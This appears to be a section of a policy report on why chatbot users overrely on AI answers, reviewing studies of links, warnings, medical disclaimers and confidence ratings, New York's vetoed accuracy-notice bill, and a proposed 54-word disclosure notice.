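The belief that somebody else has checked a chatbot's answers probably explains a small part of overreliance. F-Secure's survey gives a rough idea of how large that part could be. In it, 35.5% of chatbot users said they rarely or never check answers, and 10.5% didn't say that checking was their responsibility. Suppose that those 10.5% all hold the belief and rarely or never check. The other 25 percentage points then come from the remaining 89.5% of users, so 28% of that group rarely or never check. If correcting the belief brought everyone to that rate, the overall share would fall from 35.5% to 28%, or by about a fifth.

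That assumes the belief has a very strong effect. If only half of the believers rarely or never check, correcting them would reduce the total by less than two points, or about 5%. Much of the rest would be due to fluent wording, habit, earlier good answers and the many cases where checking wasn't worth the effort.

Vaguer beliefs could matter more. Many of the users CNTI interviewed treated links as proof that an answer was accurate. Someone can also accept responsibility for checking answers while assuming that the worst mistakes are caught before users see them. That person would count as a non-believer in this calculation. Nobody has measured how common that assumption is or how it affects checking.

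An experiment could settle the question by giving four groups of ordinary users the same answers, 9% of them wrong. The first group would get no information about checks. Researchers would truthfully tell the second that the company had tested the model but that nobody had compared these answers with evidence. They would tell the third that a professional had checked each answer, and explain the deception afterwards. The fourth would get a general warning about mistakes, because telling people that nobody checked the answers also warns them, which could itself make them more careful.

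Participants would need to have real money at stake. A check could cost them 10 pence and an uncaught error £5, which would make checking worthwhile when the chance of error is above 2%. For some questions, the researchers could reduce the £5 penalty to 50 pence. Checking would then be worthwhile only above a 20% chance of error, so a belief in hidden checks should do no harm. The researchers would record every source that participants opened, and ask about phone calls and other checks that this record would miss.

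Comparing the group given no information with the group told that nobody had checked the answers would show how much people's existing beliefs reduce their own checking. A week before the experiment, the researchers should ask all participants what they think happens to a chatbot's answer before they see it. If believing in hidden checks makes people check less, the difference between the groups should come mainly from participants who said that somebody checks the answers.

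The experiment would need to be large. If one user in ten holds the belief, and correcting it makes half of those people start checking, the overall rate of checking rises by only five percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 35% to 40%, the researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group, or 6,000 in all. Warren and colleagues recruited 5,151 for theirs.

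## Which disclosures change what users do

Companies could correct mistaken beliefs about hidden checks and also give users information that helps them decide which answers to check. Most chatbots already show a general warning, and many add links. They could also show the model's confidence in a particular answer, its error rate on similar questions, and who, if anyone, checked the answer.

A warning that appears with every answer can't help readers tell good answers from bad ones, because it is the same for both. Suppose a chatbot is right 91 times in 100, as Google's AI Overviews were in Oumi's test, and a warning makes someone reject ten of its answers at random. On average, that person rejects about nine right answers and one wrong one. The warning helps only if it makes people check answers instead of just doubting them. Links and confidence ratings vary from answer to answer, so they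 could help people judge which answers to trust. But many experiments measure only trust, which can fall without people getting better at judging answers.

### Links, explanations and contradictions

The best evidence on judgement comes from Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In June 2024 they watched over video calls as 16 people used ChatGPT. Each person thought aloud while answering one question on general knowledge, one on health or law, and one in mathematics. Participants could send as many messages as they liked and open ChatGPT's sources, but couldn't search the web themselves.

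ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of the 48 tasks and wrong in 13. Participants ended up agreeing with 33 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones, and they were about as confident when misled as when not. They then repeated the tasks with suggested follow-up prompts, such as one asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong. In 47 repeated tasks, they corrected only three wrong answers, but their confidence rose in 19 tasks.

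Participants relied on ChatGPT more when it explained its answer and less when it contradicted itself. Many also wanted sources. One question was how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and a participant who had accepted its answer noticed the error only after checking the sources. Across both rounds, participants answered correctly 11 times when ChatGPT had given a wrong answer, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources.

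Sixteen people are too few to establish much, so Kim and colleagues ran an experiment with 308 American adults in August 2024. Each participant answered eight factual questions with two options, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right. Each question came with an answer from Theta, the fictitious chatbot that Chen and colleagues also used later. The answer was either right or wrong, came with or without an explanation, and came with or without three links to real, relevant pages. Every participant saw each of the eight combinations once.

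| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links | 73% | 68% |
| An explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more, whether it was right or wrong. Links were more useful. When shown without an explanation, links raised agreement with right answers by six points and lowered agreement with wrong answers by ten. People who saw neither links nor explanations agreed more with the wrong answers than with the right ones, probably because the wrong answers to these difficult questions sounded more plausible.

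The best format depends on how accurate the chatbot is. With Theta, people did best with links alone, getting 52.6% of the questions right, compared with 51.5% when they also had an explanation. If they had behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 91% of the time, they would have got about 70% right with links alone and 75% with both. They would have got 91% right by accepting every answer. People would surely agree more often with a better chatbot, so these figures aren't forecasts. But they show how a disclosure that reduces overreliance on a poor chatbot could make people worse off with a good one.

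Participants opened at least one link for about 26% of the answers that had links, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who left the links closed and about 20% when there were no links. Participants chose whether to click, so part of the difference may be that more careful people opened the links.

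People were also less likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. In the Brazil question, one version of Theta's answer was "yes", but the population figures that followed, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put Brazil's share at only about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people agreed with them 70% of the time, compared with 83% for consistent ones. The researchers hadn't planned these contradictions, and they occurred in just three questions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the gap. Still, software that highlights contradictions would warn readers when they have a specific reason to doubt an answer.

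Theta's links led to good pages, but bad links can do harm. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed a representative sample of 4,927 American adults text from Google's AI Overviews for nine searches, on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Links increased people's trust in the text just as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, got a slightly different result. They had 303 people ask ChatGPT their own questions, and added no links, one link or five to the answers. Links raised trust, but five links raised it no more than one did. People trusted answers with randomly chosen links less than answers with relevant ones. Participants could see a link's address by hovering over it, which may have made irrelevant websites easier to spot. Participants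 checked the links for only 193 of 1,976 answers, about 10%.

So links can improve the judgement of people who use them, but they may also reassure people who don't, as CNTI's interviews suggested.

### General warnings

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared a general warning about a language model's limitations with two other measures. Bo and colleagues gave 400 people logic problems from the American law school admission test or asked them to estimate a number from a picture, such as how many chickpeas it showed. Participants answered alone, read the model's advice and then answered again. One group saw the warning with the advice, another saw uncertain words highlighted, and a third got advice that implied the answer without stating it. The measures reduced overreliance, but they generally didn't make people better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice.

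*PaperTrail* (2026), which presents a tool for tracing claims in scholarly answers to their evidence, gives slightly more support for warnings. It cites controlled tests in which simple, persistent warnings could be effective, while highlighting and hidden answers often slowed people down without reliably improving their judgement.

In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) concludes that warnings have little effect, but the evidence is weak. Fifty-two people read short paragraphs about finance, medicine and AI, some of which had a disclaimer, and rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them. The average rating was 3.40 out of 5 when the disclaimer was in bold, 3.26 when it was in a banner at the top, and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. People can't have been influenced by a disclaimer that wasn't there, so these ratings don't measure influence very well. However, one respondent said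 the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information.

A warning can also change people's opinion of a chatbot without changing what they do, as in the experiment on flattering chatbots described earlier.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

Chatbots used to include more warnings in their answers about health. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) sent 500 common medical questions to models from five companies, three times each. They counted a disclaimer only if the model stated that it wasn't a medical professional or wasn't qualified to give medical advice, so advice to see a doctor didn't count.

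| Year of model | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the mix of companies changed from year to year. But the rate also fell among OpenAI's models, from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5. Sharma and colleagues report a similar decline for questions about medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a 2025 model that put a disclaimer in 69% of its answers about chest X-rays and roughly a quarter of those about mammograms and skin.

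*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) is a newer study that covers only mental health. The researchers described 19 cases to 41 models, writing each case as if a clinician, a relative or the patient were asking. Of 35,055 answers, 11% contained a disclaimer. The rate was 14% for patients and relatives and 6% for clinicians. Mental health was one of the subjects on which Sharma and colleagues found the most disclaimers, so the 11% rate doesn't mean that disclaimers have become more common again since 2025.

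Flathers and colleagues found no clear trend in disclaimer use across generations of models. Twenty-one models included a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 91%. The newest OpenAI and Google models in the sample almost never included one.

Models still often tell people to see a professional, and 85% of the answers in that study did so. Reis (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, put 227 real patients' questions to four models in July 2025, and 97% of the answers indicated that the person should consult a professional. The models gave more urgent advice when the symptoms were more serious. So most models now seldom describe their own limitations but still tell people where to get proper advice. For someone with chest pain, that advice is probably more useful than "I am not a doctor". None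 of these studies measured whether anyone followed the advice, and all three sent questions directly to the models, so they don't cover warnings that a chatbot app itself displays.

### Stated confidence

A model's expressions of doubt help users most when they appear mainly in wrong answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that the models of the time seldom expressed doubt, even when they were wrong. When the researchers asked models to express their confidence, an average of 47% of the confident answers were wrong. In a game that rewarded people for relying on right answers and penalized them for relying on wrong ones, participants relied heavily on the AI's answers, whether or not those answers contained words of certainty. The researchers also found that people who rate answers for training tend to prefer those that express no doubt, which may have taught models to sound sure.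 Newer models admit ignorance more often, so the 47% figure is probably out of date.

A confidence rating may also make people trust everything less. Li and Aral highlighted passages in green where the AI's confidence was high and in orange where it was low. Trust fell when people saw only orange, and fell by less when they saw both colors. People who saw the highlighting became more suspicious, but they clicked on fewer results and spent less time on them.

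Other experiments have had mixed results on whether users become more accurate when an AI expresses doubt. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictitious AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, as in the title, people agreed with it less and gave more accurate answers. The effect was weaker, and not statistically significant, for impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but...". *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), however, cites work in which hedging made people less likely to accept the AI's answers but did not improve accuracy. The results may differ partly because the AI was wrong more often in some experiments than in others. When many answers are wrong, anything that makes people agree less will tend to make them more accurate.

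Even a good confidence rating may not improve users' decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* also describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people followed an AI more when it displayed high confidence. Their decisions didn't improve, because the cases that were hard for the AI were hard for them too. A chatbot user who can look up the answer is in a better position than one who has to guess.

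The format of a disclosure also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more, without making them better at detecting errors. Marking uncertainty about the relations described in an answer led people to open fewer links and search the web less. They may have treated the marks as a substitute for checking.

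Warren and colleagues found that their eight interviewees understood confidence ratings in different ways. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or as how closely the answer followed its source. In their experiment, confidence ratings and sources had small effects on how people judged an answer. Those effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right.

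### Error rates and statements about who checked

Telling people that, say, 9% of answers to a particular kind of question are wrong would help them decide whether an answer is worth checking. A general warning like "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is too vague for that. However, no published experiment seems to have put a real error rate next to a chatbot's answers and recorded how many people then checked them.

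Research on other AI systems suggests that people would pay some attention to a published accuracy figure. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach showed in 2019 that people's trust in a prediction program depended on both its advertised accuracy and the accuracy they saw. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reports that Rechkemmer and Yin found that a model's stated confidence affected what people believed about its answers, but observed accuracy had more influence on whether they accepted them. People in those experiments learned which answers were right. Chatbot users often don't, so a published figure could matter more to them.

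Li and Aral also tested a percentage that resembled a quality score. They told some people that between 65% and 95% of users had found an answer helpful, and others that between 5% and 35% had. The researchers had picked the figures at random, but people who saw the low ones trusted the answers less. Even a meaningless number can therefore change people's trust, so an error rate needs to come from a proper test.

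The evidence is thinnest for a statement of who checked what, since even certification labels vouch for a whole system, not for one answer.

### The implied truth effect

When a warning appears on only some items, people may think the others have passed a check. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *The Implied Truth Effect*. In their first experiment, with 5,271 people, warnings on some false news headlines made people believe those headlines less and the unlabeled ones slightly more.

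In the second experiment, 1,568 people decided which headlines they would consider sharing on social media. A group that saw no labels would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. A second group saw warnings on some false headlines, and would consider sharing 16.1% of the false headlines with a warning but 36.2% of those without one. A third group also saw labels confirming that some true headlines were true, and would consider sharing 26.9% of the unlabeled false ones. This group could tell that nobody had checked the unlabeled headlines.

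Readers are sometimes right to trust unmarked claims more when software has marked others. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 claims and nine are wrong. If software examines all of them and marks six of the nine, only three of the other 94 are wrong, or about 3%. But if the software examines only ten claims at random and is equally good at spotting errors, about 8.5% of the unmarked claims will be wrong on average, barely below the original 9%. Readers can't tell from the marks how many claims the software examined.

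The old double-check button in Google's Gemini raised this problem. Google had found too little information about some of the statements it left unhighlighted, and a user could easily have assumed that they had passed. The implied truth effect could also explain why word-by-word marks increased agreement in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, though that is a guess. No experiment seems to have tested the effect directly on chatbot answers. It may be weaker there, because people know that fact-checkers assess news stories, while chatbot users may see the marks as part of the AI's output. A company could avoid the problem by giving every claim a status, including "not checked".

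### Privacy policies and other reassuring documents

A document can also reassure people who have never read it. In *Americans and Online Privacy* (2003), Turow reported a survey of 1,200 American adults who used the internet at home. Fifty-seven percent believed that a website with a privacy policy wouldn't share their personal information with other websites or companies, but a privacy policy can state that the company shares everything.

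In a 2014 Pew Research Center quiz, 52% of internet users still answered "true" to the statement that a company with a privacy policy keeps all the information it collects confidential. Some of them may have been guessing, so fewer than 52% may have firmly believed it. But only 44% gave the right answer, even though websites had been posting these policies for well over a decade.

People are less likely to read a promise of accuracy into "ChatGPT can make mistakes" than a promise of privacy into "privacy policy", despite the comment from Todkar's respondent. The risk of misunderstanding is greater with documents whose names suggest protection, such as a "safety framework" or a "responsible scaling policy". Someone who hears that a company has published one might assume it covers wrong answers about tax. Nobody seems to have surveyed chatbot users about what they think these documents promise.

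### New York's bill on accuracy notices

New York came close to requiring a general warning by law. The legislature passed bill A 3411 on 9 March 2026, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill*. It would have taken effect 90 days after the governor signed it. In Pluribus News's *N.Y. lawmakers pass chatbot disclosure requirement*, a lawyer at the same firm said it would probably be the first law of its kind in the United States.

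A bill published by the New York State Senate would have required the owner, licensee or operator of a generative AI system to "clearly and conspicuously display a notice" that its output may be inaccurate. An earlier version on the Senate's website would have required a warning that the output may be "inaccurate and/or inappropriate".

Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill on 20 November. In *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, Campbell (2026) reports that Hochul called it an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach". It would have covered artistic work that nobody expects to be factual, and she thought it might violate constitutional protections for free speech. Trade groups representing companies such as OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against the bill, and Netflix and the Motion Picture Association had lobbied the governor about it.

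The bill's sponsors, Clyde Vanel and Kristen Gonzalez, had introduced it after Meta's chatbot invented sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers, including both of them. Vanel told Campbell that he hopes to agree on a compromise with the governor next year.

Hochul's veto probably makes little difference to most users. ChatGPT already displays a warning like the one the bill would have required, though Grok has one only in its terms of service. The bill also wouldn't have required companies to publish an error rate or disclose whether anyone had checked an answer. Hochul's objection about fiction has some merit, but a narrower bill could cover only products that people use to find facts.

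California has a more specific law for healthcare, AB 3030. Since January 2025, it has required clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about their health to disclose this and explain how to reach a human. Clinics don't need the notice if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. If the clinic follows the law, a patient who knows about it and gets no notice can therefore conclude that somebody checked the message. The EU's AI Act also requires that people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, but this rule doesn't cover whether the answers are accurate.

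### A sample notice

A company could include all the missing information in 54 words:

> AI software wrote this answer using the web pages linked below. Nobody checked its facts before you saw it. In our latest test, 9 in 100 answers to questions like this were wrong. If you act on a wrong answer, you will probably bear the loss yourself. You can check anything important by opening the links.

The 9 in 100 figure is a placeholder from Oumi's test of AI Overviews. If the chatbot hadn't searched, the first sentence would have to be "AI software wrote this answer without searching the web", and the last would have to recommend another source.

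| Part of the notice | Experimental support |
|---|---|
| How the software made the answer | Little: an explanation of AI search had no average effect on trust in Li and Aral's experiment |
| Nobody checked it | None with chatbots; the headline experiments suggest that labeling only some items misleads people |
| How often such answers are wrong | Indirect, from experiments on stated accuracy and confidence |
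| Who bears the loss | None |
| Open the links | Some: good links improved judgement in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but most people never opened one |

Li and Aral tested Google's own explanation, which emphasized "high quality web results". It increased trust among people who had never used generative AI. A plainer explanation might not, but a company that writes its own notice will be tempted to make it reassuring.

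The sentence about losses is a fair summary for most users, but it includes "probably" because the law varies by country and type of harm. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) points out that malpractice law determines who is responsible when a clinician's advice harms a patient, and that nothing equivalent covers a chatbot.

### Objections to the notice

People may stop paying attention to the notice after seeing it a few dozen times. Bo and colleagues acknowledge in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* that the effect of a fixed disclaimer may not last. A company could show the notice only for risky questions, but then users might think that answers without it had passed a check. It would be better to keep a short notice on every answer and change the details, such as the error rate and whether the chatbot searched. Some evidence for this comes from computer security. In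 *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) found that over three weeks, people heeded warnings for longer when the warnings' appearance changed than when it stayed the same.

A single error rate can also mislead, because some questions are much harder than others. A chatbot that gets 1% of easy questions and 17% of hard ones wrong has an average error rate of 9% if people ask equal numbers of each. If a tax answer is worth checking when the chance of error is above 2%, a user who sees only the 9% average would check every answer, including many easy ones that didn't need it. The company could publish separate rates for subjects such as tax, medicine and news. With 1,000 graded answers on a subject and an error rate of 9%, the margin of error is about 1.8 points. Twenty subjects would take 20,000 answers, which 83 reviewers could check in a day at two minutes each.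 Questions within a subject would still vary in difficulty, so a reliable confidence rating for each answer would be better if a company could produce one.

The hardest problem is that companies could improve their published error rate without improving their answers. They could choose easy questions, count only severe errors, as Pieces Technologies did, or have the chatbot decline difficult questions. Existing laws on publishing safety tests, such as California's SB 53, don't require an error rate, so they don't set rules for one. An outside body could draw new questions from real use for each test, keep them secret until the test was over, and publish the share the chatbot declined next to the share it got wrong. The questions would have to be new each time, or a company could stop answering the ones it had failed, as Bing did with its AI summaries after NPR's test.
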